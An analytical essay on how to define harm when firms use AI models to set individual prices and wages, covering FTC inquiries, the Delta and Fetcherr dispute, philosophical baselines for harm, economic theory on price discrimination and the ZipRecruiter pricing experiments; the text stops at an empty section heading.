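# Defining harm when AI systems set individual prices, wages and terms

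## How individual prices are set, and what a definition of harm must settle

Personalised pricing means using data about a person to set the price they are offered, usually to match what the seller predicts they will accept. Companies can use the same methods to set one worker's pay or the terms of one customer's contract. The idea is older than the technology, and Josh Pauzé of *Reason* magazine, quoted in The Week's *Retail* (2026), compares it to haggling. But people who haggle know that the price is negotiable, whereas an online shopper normally sees one price and no sign of what others are offered.

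Economists use the term price discrimination for price differences that cost differences do not explain. The term does not imply wrongdoing or harm. A student discount, for example, is price discrimination and is usually lawful. People who agree on every fact of a case can still disagree about whether a price difference harms anyone, because they compare the customer's deal with different baselines.

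### From random prices to a price for one person

A seller would like to know each customer's willingness to pay, the highest price at which that person would still buy, but it observes only whether the person bought at the price shown. To set individual prices from these records, the seller varies prices at random, fits a model of demand to the responses, predicts how a new customer will respond to different prices, and picks the one with the highest predicted profit.

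Suppose a shop's headphones cost it $20 a pair. For a few weeks it shows each visitor a price of $40, $60 or $80, chosen at random, because ordinary sales records can mislead. If the shop has always raised prices before Christmas, its records show high sales at high prices, and a model fitted to them could imply that higher prices increase sales. When prices are random, any systematic difference in sales between $40 and $80 is due to the price.

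The shop then fits a demand model, a formula q(p, x) for the probability that a visitor with characteristics x buys at price p. The characteristics might include the visitor's device, location, past purchases and the site the visitor came from. Here are some invented results for two kinds of visitor.

| Price | Work-computer visitors who buy | Profit per such visitor | Coupon-site visitors who buy | Profit per such visitor |
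|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 50% | $10.00 | 40% | $8.00 |
| $60 | 45% | $18.00 | 18% | $7.20 |
| $80 | 33% | $19.80 | 8% | $4.80 |

When a new visitor arrives, the shop enters that person's data, x, into the model, which predicts the chance of a sale, q(p, x), at each price p. The shop then chooses the price with the highest expected profit, (p − c) × q(p, x), where c is the cost of the item. It offers the item for $80 to someone on a work computer and for $40 to someone from the coupon site.

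Suppose the shop had to charge everyone the same price, and the two kinds of visitor were equally common. It would earn the most by charging $60, the optimal uniform price, which would bring in an average of $12.60 per visitor. With individual prices it earns $13.90, about 10% more. A work-computer visitor who would have paid up to $90 keeps $30 of value at the uniform price but only $10 at the individual one. Consumer surplus, the standard measure of what customers gain from a market, is the total of this leftover value across everyone who buys.

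Real systems use many more variables and smaller price steps, and a firm may continue to randomise a small share of prices to keep its model current. Even so, an "individual" price is based on a prediction of how people who resemble the customer behave, and that prediction can be very wrong for any one person. Two-thirds of the work-computer visitors who see the $80 price leave without buying, so it does not measure what each visitor is willing to pay.

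The seller also doesn't have to change the listed price. In FTC (2025), staff at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, describe a hypothetical pharmacy that leaves its regular customers out of a promotion because it infers that they will buy anyway. Everyone sees the same shelf price, but the regulars pay more. In another hypothetical, a shop puts more expensive baby thermometers at the top of the search results for someone it has profiled as a new parent. No price changes, but the parent may well spend more.

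Pay can be set the same way. A delivery platform varies the amount it offers for a job, records who accepts, and fits a model of acceptance, a(w, x), for pay w and worker characteristics x. It then offers the amount that maximises (v − w) × a(w, x), where v is the value of the completed job to the platform. The reservation wage, the lowest pay a person would accept for the work, takes the place of willingness to pay, and the firm gains by lowering its offer towards it. In October 2026, the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said people deserve to know whether firms use personal data to find the highest price a customer will pay and the lowest pay a worker will accept (Smalley, 2026, *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*).

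### Five practices that people confuse

Much of the public argument runs together practices that work differently and raise different objections.

| Practice | What moves the price | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic pricing | Supply and demand over time | An airline adds 20% to a fare once the flight is a quarter full. |
| Random price test | A random draw | A grocery app shows half its shoppers eggs at $3.99 and the other half the same eggs at $4.29. |
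| Group discount | Membership of an announced group | A cinema sells students half-price tickets. |
| Risk-based pricing | The expected cost of serving the person | A car insurer charges more to a driver with two recent crashes. |
| Personalised pricing | A prediction of what this person will accept | A shop sends a coupon only to customers it predicts will not buy without one. |

*AI is coming for the cheap seats on busy flight routes* (Constantin, 2026) describes airlines replacing old rules of thumb with models that weigh dozens of variables and adjust fares continuously, which tends to raise fares on busy routes and can lower them on quiet ones. If everyone who asks at the same moment gets the same fare, this is still dynamic pricing rather than personalized pricing, no matter how complex the model is.

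Random price tests can be mistaken for personalised pricing. If two shoppers compare phones and find different prices for the same eggs, that does not show that the prices were personalised, because random assignment could produce the same difference. The National Consumers League (NCL, 2026) cites a Consumer Reports investigation of such pricing experiments at Instacart. Such a test does show that the firm is collecting the data needed to model demand.

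Firms can also combine the practices. An insurer might base a premium on expected claims, which is risk-based pricing, and then add a margin for customers it predicts will not shop around, which is personalised pricing. A group discount gradually becomes a personalised price as the groups shrink and the seller stops announcing them.

The policy statement that the FTC proposed in August 2026 bases its definition on the inputs to the price. Paul, Weiss (2026), a law firm, summarises it as the use of consumer data, such as browsing history and location, to set individualised prices. This is close to the definition above, and it leaves obvious room for dispute over what counts as data about the consumer.

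### How common it is

Nobody outside the companies knows what share of prices are personal. The research summaries that FTC staff published in January 2025 are still the most detailed official evidence. The agency had ordered eight intermediaries, firms that sell pricing tools and advice to other firms, to hand over documents. According to the FTC's announcement, staff had reviewed material from six of them: Mastercard, Accenture, PROS, Bloomreach, Revionics and McKinsey.

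The tools that FTC staff examined ranged from those that set prices for a group of stores to those that tailored offers to one shopper. They could use data such as location, purchase history, mouse movements and items left in an online basket. Some could set a personal price, discount or quote based on an estimate of the customer's price sensitivity. The intermediaries offering these tools had at least 250 clients in total, including grocers, clothing retailers and department stores. Several advertised revenue growth of 2–5%, and several claimed profit margin gains of 1–4%.

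The figure of 250 counts all the intermediaries' clients, including businesses that sell only to other businesses and a grocer that uses a tool to set one price per store, so it does not measure how many firms set individual prices for consumers. Some of the intermediaries disputed that their tools set individual prices at all. Every worked example in the summaries is hypothetical, because the agency could not publish confidential business information. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, nonetheless said in the announcement that retailers "frequently" use personal information to set tailored prices. The staff's text is more careful and mostly describes what a firm could do with the tools.

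Ferguson, then a commissioner in the minority, voted against publication. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he complained of "hypothetical use cases rather than robust factual findings". This criticism seems right on the narrow question of prevalence. The summaries show that a market for the tools exists, but not how often anyone uses them on an individual.

Under Ferguson, the agency has sought information from the sellers themselves. In August 2026 it said its proposed policy statement arose from a concern that personalised pricing is becoming more prevalent in markets that did not previously vary prices by personal data, according to Greenberg Traurig's summary, *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Regarding 'Personalized Pricing'* (2026). On 28 October the FTC (2026) opened an inquiry into personalised pricing and compensation. According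 to Wenk's *FTC orders companies including Delta to turn over data on personalized pricing* (2026), it sent orders to Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target, and said it had "learned nothing" about actual pricing decisions from its earlier study. The companies have 45 days to reply after receiving the orders, so their answers are not due before mid-December 2026. Legislators in at least 30 states are also considering bills on price disclosure and transparency.

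Some of the nine have already issued denials. Wenk quotes Walmart's chief executive, John Furner, as promising that a shopper's income, shopping history, urgency or presumed ability to pay "won't change the price". Target says it does not use personal information "to raise prices for guests". A retailer could keep Target's promise while sending personal discounts to some customers and withholding them from others, as the pharmacy does.

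### The dispute over Delta and Fetcherr

Delta has talked about AI pricing more openly than most airlines, but it is still hard to establish whether the airline personalises fares. Its pricing software comes from Fetcherr, an Israeli company that supplies several carriers. At an investor day in November 2024, Glen Hauenstein, then Delta's president, described a "full reengineering" of pricing that would end in a price available "on that flight, on that time, to you, the individual". Ivanova (2025) reported the remark in July 2025 in *Delta moves toward eliminating set prices in favor of AI that determines*, adding that AI was by then setting about 3% of fares and that Delta wanted 20% by the end of that year.

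Ivanova's article described the 20% as prices "individually determined using AI". Constellation Research's *Delta starting to scale its AI-driven dynamic pricing system* (2025) gives the same figures as a share of domestic fares under dynamic pricing, and quotes Hauenstein as saying that the work was "still in the test phase". The percentages measure how much of the network the software had reached, not how many passengers, if any, got an individual price.

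Three senators wrote to Delta about its pricing, and Peter Carter, the airline's chief external affairs officer, replied on 31 July 2025 (Delta, 2025). He denied that Delta had ever used, was testing or planned to use any fare product that "targets customers with individualized prices based on personal data". He said that Fetcherr's system used aggregated data and recommended both price increases and decreases, and that human analysts oversaw its recommendations. He also said that Delta shared no personal information with Fetcherr and filed its fares publicly several times a day, and that customers could compare prices without signing in.

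One of the three senators, Gallego (2025), answered that the use of aggregated data would be "welcome news" but that Delta was telling investors one thing and the public another. A group of technologists and former officials then challenged the denial in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). They pointed out that Delta had not defined "personal data", a term that companies often confine to names, email addresses and phone numbers, and that Fetcherr had removed a blog post describing a move from "segments of thousands" to "segments of one" and "truly personalized" offers based on past purchases and customer lifetime value. Their most useful point is that a price can differ from person to person without personal data in this narrow sense. Browser, device and approximate location may predict price sensitivity well enough, even when the airline cannot identify the customer.

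None of that shows Delta doing it. The group also described an industry messaging standard that lets a travel site pass a frequent flyer number to an airline, which can then tailor its offer, but this shows only that airlines can do so. Gary Leff, a travel writer who has followed Delta's plans closely, accepts that the present system runs on aggregated market information. In *Delta Will Use AI To Cut Costs And Set A Different Ticket*, Leff (2026) argues that Delta answered a question about current practice and passed this off as an answer about its intentions. This is not quite fair, because Delta does deny plans in the letter. But the denial ends with the words "based on personal data", so it does not cover an individual price built on anything Delta does not count as personal data.

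Delta's statements to investors and to senators could both be true. If Fetcherr's software calculates a new fare for each search from the route, the date and current demand, then "you, the individual" get a price produced at that moment, but anyone else making the same search then would get the same price. If the device or browsing session also affects the fare, Delta is personalising prices under the definition used here, whatever it calls the data. Checking this would require inspecting the software's inputs and comparing simultaneous searches by different people, and Delta has not published the material needed for either.

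### What a harm standard has to settle

Even though we know every fact in the headphone example, it is still unclear whether the shop has harmed the work-computer visitor who pays $80. Deciding this requires a harm standard, which is a rule that answers four questions.

Whether a deal leaves someone worse off depends on the baseline, which is the alternative situation used for comparison. The visitor has lost $20 compared with paying the uniform price of $60, but has gained compared with the shop selling no headphones, since they chose to buy them.

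A definition of harm must specify a comparator, the person or group against whose treatment someone's own is judged. The comparator might be a single coupon-site visitor who pays half as much, or everyone of another sex or race. In the second case, the comparison depends on whether visitors using work computers differ from other visitors in a protected characteristic, a trait on which the law restricts differences in treatment.

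*Which differences are justified?* Suppose visitors on work computers return their headphones more often, and the extra returns cost the shop an average of $15 per sale. That would account for $15 of the $40 gap between the two prices. Someone still has to decide whether predicting that these visitors will tolerate a higher price is an acceptable reason for the other $25.

A definition of harm must settle how large a price gap has to be to matter. Small differences turn up by chance in any set of prices, and some real ones are too small to matter. A 40-cent difference on a pair of headphones is probably too small, but the same difference on each of a hundred groceries a week adds up to about $2,000 a year.

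## Choose the baseline: worse off than in what situation?

The headphone buyer is worse off compared with one baseline and better off compared with another, and both comparisons are correct. Whether the shop harmed this buyer depends on which baseline we choose, and philosophers who write about harm have worked on much the same choice for decades.

Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, discusses two views. On the historical view, an event harms you if it leaves you worse off than you were before. On the counterfactual view, it harms you if it leaves you worse off than you would otherwise have been. The counterfactual view has more defenders, partly because comparing before and after can lead us to blame the wrong cause. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, describes a doctor who slows the decline of a patient with a worsening disease. The patient feels worse after the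 treatment, even though it helped. A shop that raises its price by only $1 when its costs rise by $2 is in a similar position to the doctor.

"Would otherwise have been" is still vague, since a seller could have done many other things. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, make it precise by adding a default utility, d. Utility is a score for how good an outcome is for the person, and the default is the score against which to judge the actual outcome. On their definition, an action harms someone when two conditions hold:

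1. The outcome is worse for the person than the default: u(o) < d, where u(o) is the utility of the actual outcome, o.
2. The action, rather than some alternative action, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

They add a third condition for what they call strict harm: the alternative would not have turned out even worse.

Without the first condition, the definition would cover far too much. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but few people would say that Batman harmed him, because Robin had no reason to expect them. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received a new set every season, the default would be that he gets the clubs, and Batman would harm him by keeping them. Prices have the same problem, because a customer would always have been better off paying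 less. The default has to specify which lower price, if any, the customer could expect. Beckers and colleagues deliberately give no general method for choosing the default.

### Five verdicts on one customer

Suppose a phone app costs its maker $4 a month for each subscriber. Ana would pay up to $20 a month for it, Ben $16, Cara $11 and Dan $8. (We take these figures at face value for now, although some people's willingness to pay rests on mistaken beliefs about the product.) If the firm must charge everyone the same price, it makes the most profit at $16. Ana and Ben subscribe, and the firm makes $12 from each, or $24 in total. It would make $21 in total at $11, and $16 at $20 or $8.

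The firm can do better by dividing its customers into segments, groups that each get their own price.

| How the firm sets prices | Prices | Who subscribes | Consumer surplus | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price for everyone | $16 | Ana, Ben | $4 | $24 |
| A separate price for each person | $20, $16, $11, $8 | All four | $0 | $39 |
| Ana and Ben in one segment, Cara and Dan in the other | $16 and $8 | All four | $7 | $32 |
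| Ana alone, the other three together | $20 and $11 | Ana, Ben, Cara | $5 | $30 |

The last row is awkward because customers' total surplus rises from $4 to $5, but all of it goes to Ben. Ana, who kept $4 of value at the uniform price, now keeps nothing.

Whether the firm has harmed Ana depends on the baseline, and five baselines come up often. We need a few more invented facts to apply them. Last month the firm charged everyone $14. A regulator thinks a 50% markup on cost is reasonable. If the firm could not use personal data, it would charge $16 and offer students an announced half-price rate, for which Cara and Dan would qualify.

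| Baseline | What Ana would pay | Ana's loss when she pays $20 |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | Nothing, and she has no app | $0 |
| Optimal uniform price | $16 | $4 |
| Previous price | $14 | $6 |
| Cost plus 50% | $6 | $14 |
| Price without personal data | $16 | $4 |

In the formal definition, Ana's actual utility is 0 and each baseline gives a different d. The second condition holds in every row because the firm could have charged her less. The verdict therefore depends only on the first condition, which fails if the default is no deal and holds for the other four baselines.

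*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) also gives a formula for the size of a harm: max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)), where o′ is the outcome of the best alternative. Ana's losses in the table are calculated this way. The "min" matters when even the best alternative falls short of the default. In the paper's example, a diner should tip $20 but has only $5 and leaves $1, so the waiter's loss is $4 rather than $19. The paper also allows the default to be a range, so a price slightly above the usual one need not count as harm.

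The uniform price and the price without personal data give the same answer for Ana, but different answers for Cara. When the firm prices Ana separately, Cara pays $11, which is all the app is worth to her. She would not have subscribed at a uniform price of $16, so she has lost nothing compared with that baseline. Without personal data, she would have paid the student rate of $8, so compared with that baseline she has lost $3.

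### No deal

This baseline is easy to apply. If people buy voluntarily and understand what they are buying, the sale leaves them no worse off than no sale, and a regulator can conclude this without data on costs or demand. The baseline also has philosophical support. Immerman argues that a good baseline holds outside factors constant, replaces the action with something neutral, and allows for harms that people were obliged to cause. On the account that Immerman thinks meets all three tests, the baseline is how the person would have fared if you had left them alone, which for a seller means making no sale.

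If the baseline is no sale, no informed, voluntary purchase can be harmful, whatever the price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a lost hiker in the desert who has to pay $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker is better off than with no sale but worse off than with a fair one, and many philosophers still call the sale exploitative.

*Exploitation's Grounding Problem* sets out an argument that such a seller does nothing wrong. The argument assumes that the seller may walk away and leave the buyer with the next best option, which is worse for the buyer than the high-priced offer. If an act that improves on a permissible one must itself be permissible, the offer cannot be wrong. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* rejects this reasoning and argues that a deal can be morally worse than no deal even when both sides consent and benefit.

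A simpler reply for most personalised prices is that "no deal" is not what would otherwise have happened. The app's maker earns $12 a month from Ana at the uniform price of $16, so if it did not charge her $20, it would charge her $16 rather than turn her away. On the counterfactual view, Ana's baseline is therefore the uniform price. Dan would have gone without the app at that price, so his baseline is no deal, and he loses nothing if the firm offers him the app for $8.

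"Doing nothing" also means something different for an existing customer. If Ana's subscription renews automatically, a firm that does nothing keeps charging her the same price.

### The previous price

A previous price is on record, and customers usually know it. There is also good evidence that people use it to judge whether a new price is fair. In a study published in 1986, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economists Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked residents of Toronto and Vancouver to judge short stories about prices and wages. In the best known, a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm, which 82% of respondents called unfair. But when a grocer's wholesale cost of lettuce rose by 30 cents a head and the grocer raised the price by the same amount, 79% found it acceptable. The researchers concluded that people think buyers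 are entitled to the usual terms and firms to their usual profit. People's baseline is therefore the previous price adjusted for changes in cost, which avoids blaming a shop for its suppliers' price increases.

Another of their stories is very close to personalised pricing. A landlord learns that a tenant has taken a job near the house and is unlikely to move, so they raise the rent by $40 a month more than planned. Of the respondents, 91% called this unfair.

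They also found that the entitlement belongs to the person who has already dealt with the firm. When a photocopying shop cut an employee's wage from $9 an hour to the new local rate of $7, 83% of respondents thought it unfair. When the employee left and the shop paid a replacement $7, 73% thought it acceptable. So the previous price gives a new customer very little protection. A firm can also start with a high price so that charging someone more than others later doesn't count as a loss. If the app's maker had launched at $20 and cut the price for everyone but Ana, she would have lost nothing on this baseline.

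More recent surveys suggest that the previous price explains only part of what people object to. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *Does everyone have a price?*, asked 1,202 people in the Netherlands to rate fifteen pricing practices from 1 to 7. Their "net acceptability" score is the share who answered 6 or 7 minus the share who answered 1 or 2. Here are the scores for eight of the fifteen practices.

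| Practice | Net acceptability |
|---|---|
| A supermarket gives loyalty-card holders a discount | +32% |
| Students get a discount | +27% |
| A market vendor asks less from people who look poor | −22% |
| Holiday cottages cost more in school holidays | −25% |
| Umbrellas cost more when it rains, with plenty in stock | −47% |
| A supermarket charges more where its rent is high and less where it is low | −48% |
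| An airline raises fares when a flight is almost full | −56% |
| A hotel site charges Apple users more and others less | −75% |

The umbrella case is like the snow shovel case, and respondents disliked it nearly as much when the shop had almost sold out. But on balance they also rejected a market vendor's discount for poor people, even though nobody pays more than usual because of it. In a separate survey of 1,233 people, more than 80% called online price discrimination unfair to some degree, and about 65% still found it unacceptable when the question described it as a discount based on online behaviour. It hardly mattered whether the discount went to the respondent or to someone else. People who cared only about paying more than before would not object to a stranger's discount, so they seem to mind the unequal treatment as well, which concerns the comparator rather than the baseline.

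These are reactions to brief descriptions, and more than half the respondents said they had never come across online price discrimination. Opinions about fairness can't settle what harm is, but they are decent evidence of what customers expect, and the default in the formal definition is partly about expectations. The previous price seems a sensible baseline for people in a continuing relationship with a firm, such as subscribers, tenants and employees, as long as the firm can adjust it for real changes in cost.

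### Cost plus a margin

A cost-based baseline does not depend on what the firm used to charge or says it would have charged. It also roughly matches the philosopher Alan Wertheimer's idea of a fair price. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that the fair price is the one a product would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market, free of undue pressure and with both sides well informed. Such competition would push prices towards cost, including a normal return for the seller.

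The difficulty is that many digital products have low costs per customer and high fixed costs. Suppose the app's maker also spends $20 a month on servers and staff. Split among four customers, that adds $5 each, bringing the price to $9. But Dan won't pay $9, so the other three have to cover the $20, and the price rises to $10.67, which Cara is only just willing to pay. The "cost" of serving Ana has gone up by $1.67 because Dan wouldn't pay $9.

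A cost-plus baseline also counts harm that personalised pricing did not cause. Even the uniform price of $16 is well above $10.67, so by this standard the firm was harming Ana before it collected any data about her. If it was, the harm came from its market power, and a rule about personalised prices would not remove it. Cost-based prices also have less public support than the lettuce story suggests, since the Dutch respondents strongly disliked the supermarket that varied its prices with its rent.

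### The uniform price and the price without personal data

Economists usually compare personalised prices with the optimal uniform price, which isolates the effect of charging people differently. A firm that has tested prices at random can estimate this effect from its own records, as researchers did in an experiment with the job site ZipRecruiter. The underlying idea is much older. In a 1695 tract, the philosopher John Locke argued that a merchant may sell corn at a high price in a town close to famine, because that is the market price there, but may not charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually sells for £100. In modern terms, Locke accepted dynamic pricing but rejected a personal price based on one buyer's need.

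The uniform price is a flawed baseline because the firm might never have charged it. Cinemas gave student discounts long before they had customer data, and a comparison with a single price for everyone doesn't capture the full loss to someone who would have received one. It doesn't count Cara's $3 loss at all.

Comparing the deal with the price the same firm would set without personal data solves that problem. This baseline comes closest to the counterfactual view, because it is what the customer would have paid if the firm had not done what people are complaining about. But that price depends on facts the firm controls. The firm might say that without the data it would have charged everyone $25, or closed the service. Immerman discusses a similar case, in which an angry man chokes someone but would have done something far worse without his anger management classes. It would be absurd to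 conclude that the choking did no harm. Similarly, a firm should not be able to excuse a high price by pointing to a worse one that it was free to avoid.

One way to limit this is to fix the default as an action instead of a level of well-being, as *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) does. For a price, the default action might be to use the same method and objective but leave out the personal inputs. Beckers and colleagues object that anyone who takes the default action then cannot cause harm by definition, even a doctor who follows the guidelines and whose patient has a terrible reaction. This is a serious problem for a general theory of harm, but it matters less for a pricing rule, whose purpose is to tell firms in advance what they may do.

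A regulator could then ask the firm to refit its model without the personal inputs and recalculate the price. Refitting is necessary because a model built to use those inputs may give odd results if they are just blanked out. The regulator would also need to decide what counts as personal data, which Delta's denial left vague. Even so, this seems the best of the five baselines for a new customer. For an existing customer, the previous price is a useful second check.

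### What one seller's segments can do

Using a uniform price as the baseline for harm doesn't settle whether customers as a group should expect to gain or lose when a firm moves from one price to many. Economists have a fairly complete answer for markets with a single seller.

In 1985 the economist Hal Varian proved that price discrimination can raise total surplus, meaning consumer surplus plus profit, only if it raises the total amount sold. For a given number of sales, charging different prices lowers total surplus because some goods go to people who value them less than others who go without. If one group pays $8 and another $16, someone who values the product at $9 buys it while someone who values it at $15 does not. Arthur Pigou had found a special case in 1920. If demand curves are straight lines and every group already buys at the uniform price, price discrimination leaves output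 unchanged and so lowers total surplus.

In the app example, the uniform price results in two subscriptions and $28 of total surplus. The other three schemes result in three or four subscriptions and $35 or $39 of surplus. All three pass Varian's test, including the separate price for each person, which doubles sales but leaves customers with no surplus. Output is therefore a useful check on efficiency, but it doesn't show whether consumers are harmed.

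Dirk Bergemann, Benjamin Brooks and Stephen Morris worked out in 2015 exactly which splits between customers and the firm are possible. Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, restates their theorem. Some way of segmenting the market gives consumer surplus u and profit π if and only if three conditions hold:

- u ≥ 0, because nobody has to buy.
- π ≥ π\*, the profit at the optimal uniform price, because the firm can always ignore the segments.
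- u + π ≤ w\*, the surplus when everyone who values the product above its cost gets it.

In the app example, π\* is $24 and w\* is $39, so consumer surplus could be anything from $0 to $15. Consumer surplus is $4 under the uniform price, so segmentation could nearly quadruple it or reduce it to zero.

No way of dividing the four customers gets them $15; the most they can get is the $7 in the table. In a larger market, people with the same willingness to pay can go into different segments. For example, a market with 20 people like each of the four customers could be divided as follows.

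| Segment | Like Dan ($8) | Like Cara ($11) | Like Ben ($16) | Like Ana ($20) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 10 | 7 | 8 | $8 |
| Second | 0 | 10 | 7 | 7 | $11 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | $16 |

In the first segment, a price of $8 would earn the firm $4 from each of 45 people, and a price of $16 would earn $12 from each of 15. The segment has just enough customers with high valuations that both prices yield $180. If the firm picks the lower one, everyone in the segment buys. The second segment works the same way. Nobody pays more than $16, and consumer surplus is $300, or $15 for each set of four. Overall profit is $480, exactly what the firm would earn from these 80 people at a uniform price.

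*The Limits of Interval-Regulated Price Discrimination* (2024) gives the general procedure. The procedure repeatedly removes the largest possible segment of the market in which setting the price at any remaining valuation would earn the same revenue, until no customers are left.

But the firm gains nothing from this arrangement and so has no reason to choose it. A firm that knows each person's willingness to pay and is free to use it will take the whole $39. The theorem describes the outcomes segmentation can produce, and which one customers get depends on what the firm knows and who decides how it may divide them. The theorem does rule out any general claim that personalised prices must hurt consumers as a group, or must help them.

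Later work has refined the result without overturning it. Kuwahara found an error in a secondary claim, that a segmentation with a single fixed price in each segment can always reproduce one in which the firm picks at random between equally profitable prices, but this does not affect the three conditions. According to *Screening and Segmenting* (2024), Haghpanah and Siegel showed that some segmentation raises consumer surplus in nearly all markets. Tekdir (2026), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown*, studies the case where only the range of valuations is known. If valuations can run continuously up to some maximum, average consumer surplus cannot exceed about 37% of that maximum, and the market that reaches this limit needs no segmentation to do so.

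### Why competition can reverse the result

When sellers compete, every customer can pay less under personalised prices than under uniform ones. A simplified version of the classic model, published by Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives in 1988, shows why.

Two apps, Alpha and Beta, each cost $4 a month per subscriber to run, and every customer will take one or the other. Customers' preferences are spread evenly, from people who would pay $6 extra for Alpha to people who would pay $6 extra for Beta. If each firm sets one price for everyone, both charge $10. A firm that charged less would gain less from the customers it won from its rival than it lost on those it already had.

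With personal prices, the firms compete for each customer separately. If a customer prefers Alpha by $2, Beta is willing to cut its price to its cost of $4 to win them, so Alpha can charge at most $6. Across all customers, prices run from $4 to $10 and average $7. Nobody pays more than before, and the firms' profits halve. Neither firm can restore its profits by giving up personal prices alone, because each earns more with them whatever the other does.

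Real prices sometimes follow this pattern. *Personalised Pricing* (Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes how the office supplier Staples charged online visitors less if they were within 20 miles of a rival's shop. Those who paid more tended to have lower incomes.

The result depends on every consumer buying from some firm. In *Personalized Pricing and Competition*, Rhodes and Zhou (2024) used a more general model and found that the effect depends on market coverage, the share of potential customers who buy. When coverage is high, perhaps because costs are low or there are many firms, personalised pricing hurts firms and helps consumers. When coverage is low, it helps firms and hurts consumers, probably because many of a firm's customers have no other offer worth taking, so the firm can treat them much as a monopolist would. In an earlier version of the paper, Rhodes and Zhou also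 found that personalised pricing benefits consumers when firms are free to enter the market.

The technology trade group CCIA uses these findings to argue that personalised prices would help grocery shoppers, since nearly everyone buys groceries. Groceries do meet the coverage condition, but Rhodes and Zhou also find that when only some firms have the data to personalise, consumers can be worse off than if all firms did or none did. A large chain with years of loyalty-card records, competing with small shops that have none, is closer to this case than to Alpha and Beta.

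Competition also means that "without personal data" can refer to two different situations. The customer who prefers Alpha by the full $6 pays it $10 under personal pricing. If neither firm could use personal data, Alpha would still charge $10, so personal pricing costs this customer nothing. If only Alpha had to set a single price, and Beta could respond with personal offers to Alpha's customers, Alpha's most profitable price would be $7, so personal pricing costs the same customer $3. A legislature considering an industry-wide ban should make the first comparison, while a court hearing a complaint against one firm would probably make the second.

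## Count who gains and who loses

In theory, personalised prices can help or hurt customers as a group, so we need evidence from real firms. The most useful comes from ZipRecruiter, a website where employers advertise jobs and receive matching CVs. In 2015 the company let two economists set its prices at random and then test personalised ones. Dubé and Misra (2023), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, concluded that personalised prices would raise the company's profit and lower total consumer surplus, yet leave more than 60% of customers better off. Trade groups like to quote the 60% figure, which is correct for only one choice of baseline.

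### Two experiments at ZipRecruiter

ZipRecruiter is free for job seekers and charges employers a monthly subscription. Dubé and Misra studied small employers, usually with fewer than 50 staff, that had one to three jobs to fill. Their standard price was $99 a month. Employers had to describe their business and the job before they saw a price, so ZipRecruiter could use their answers to set it.

In the first experiment, ZipRecruiter quoted each of 7,867 new employers one of ten prices, chosen at random. Here are the results for five of those prices.

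| Monthly price | Employers who subscribed | Revenue per employer quoted (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| $19 | 36% | $7 |
| $99 | 24% | $24 |
| $199 | 18% | $36 |
| $249 | 17% | $42 |
| $399 | 11% | $44 |

Doubling the price from $99 to $199 lost ZipRecruiter only a quarter of its subscribers. An extra subscriber costs the company almost nothing, so revenue is close to profit, and $99 was far below the most profitable price.

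Dubé and Misra then fitted a demand model to these results. The probability that an employer with characteristics x subscribes at price p is

q(p, x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a(x) + b(x)p)),

where a(x) measures how much such an employer wants the service and b(x), normally negative, measures how strongly the price puts it off. The characteristics came from the employers' answers about such things as their state, the type of job and the benefits on offer. Coded as yes-or-no variables, the answers gave 133 characteristics, each of which could change both a and b. With that many possible effects and fewer than 8,000 employers, an ordinary fit would mistake a lot of noise for real patterns. Dubé and Misra therefore used LASSO, a method that sets weak effects to zero. They refitted the model 100 times with different random weights on the employers, and chose prices that did well on average across all 100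 versions.

The calculated optimal uniform price was $327. The model predicted revenue of $25.09 per employer at the existing price of $99, $39.01 at $327 and $46.57 with individual prices. Personalised pricing would therefore raise profit by 19% over the optimal uniform price and by 86% over the existing one.

A second experiment, in October and November 2015, tested the predictions on new employers. ZipRecruiter charged about a quarter of them $99, another quarter $249, and the rest an individual price. Its managers chose $249 over $327 because they thought customers would accept it more readily, and they capped the individual prices at $499.

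| | $99 | $249 | Individual prices, up to $499 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers who subscribed | 23% | 15% | 15% |
| Predicted revenue per employer | $25.50 | $38.37 | $41.05 |
| Actual revenue per employer | $22.57 | $37.79 | $41.59 |

The model did well, especially for the two new pricing schemes. The advantage of individual prices over $249 is less certain, as it falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.069). The experiment tested only subscriptions and revenue. Nobody can observe consumer surplus directly, so the figures for who gains and who loses come from the model.

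### The 60% who gain

Without the cap, the individual prices ranged from $126 to $6,292, with a median of $277. The claim that most customers gain is based on the 63% of employers whose individual price was below $327. The share who gain is quite different when individual prices are compared with the two standard prices that ZipRecruiter actually charged.

| Baseline | Where it comes from | Employers with a lower individual price |
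|---|---|---|
| $99 | The price before the experiments | None |
| $249 | The standard price soon afterwards | Fewer than half |
| $327 | The optimal uniform price in the model | 63% |

Dubé and Misra defend a baseline of $327 by arguing that ZipRecruiter was starting to study its demand and would have raised its price anyway. That is a good reason to reject $99, since most of the increase had nothing to do with personal data. But after studying its demand, the company settled on $249 and kept that as its base price until at least 2021. If the baseline is what the firm would have charged without personal data, $249 seems the better choice, and by that measure most employers lose.

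The 63% also includes employers who would never subscribe. The model predicts that only about 12% of employers who see a price will pay it, under either scheme. A lower price still counts as a gain for everyone who gets one, because the model calculates each employer's expected surplus, which allows for the chance of subscribing. For most of these employers, the gain is a higher chance of subscribing, though they probably still won't.

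### Why consumer surplus fell anyway

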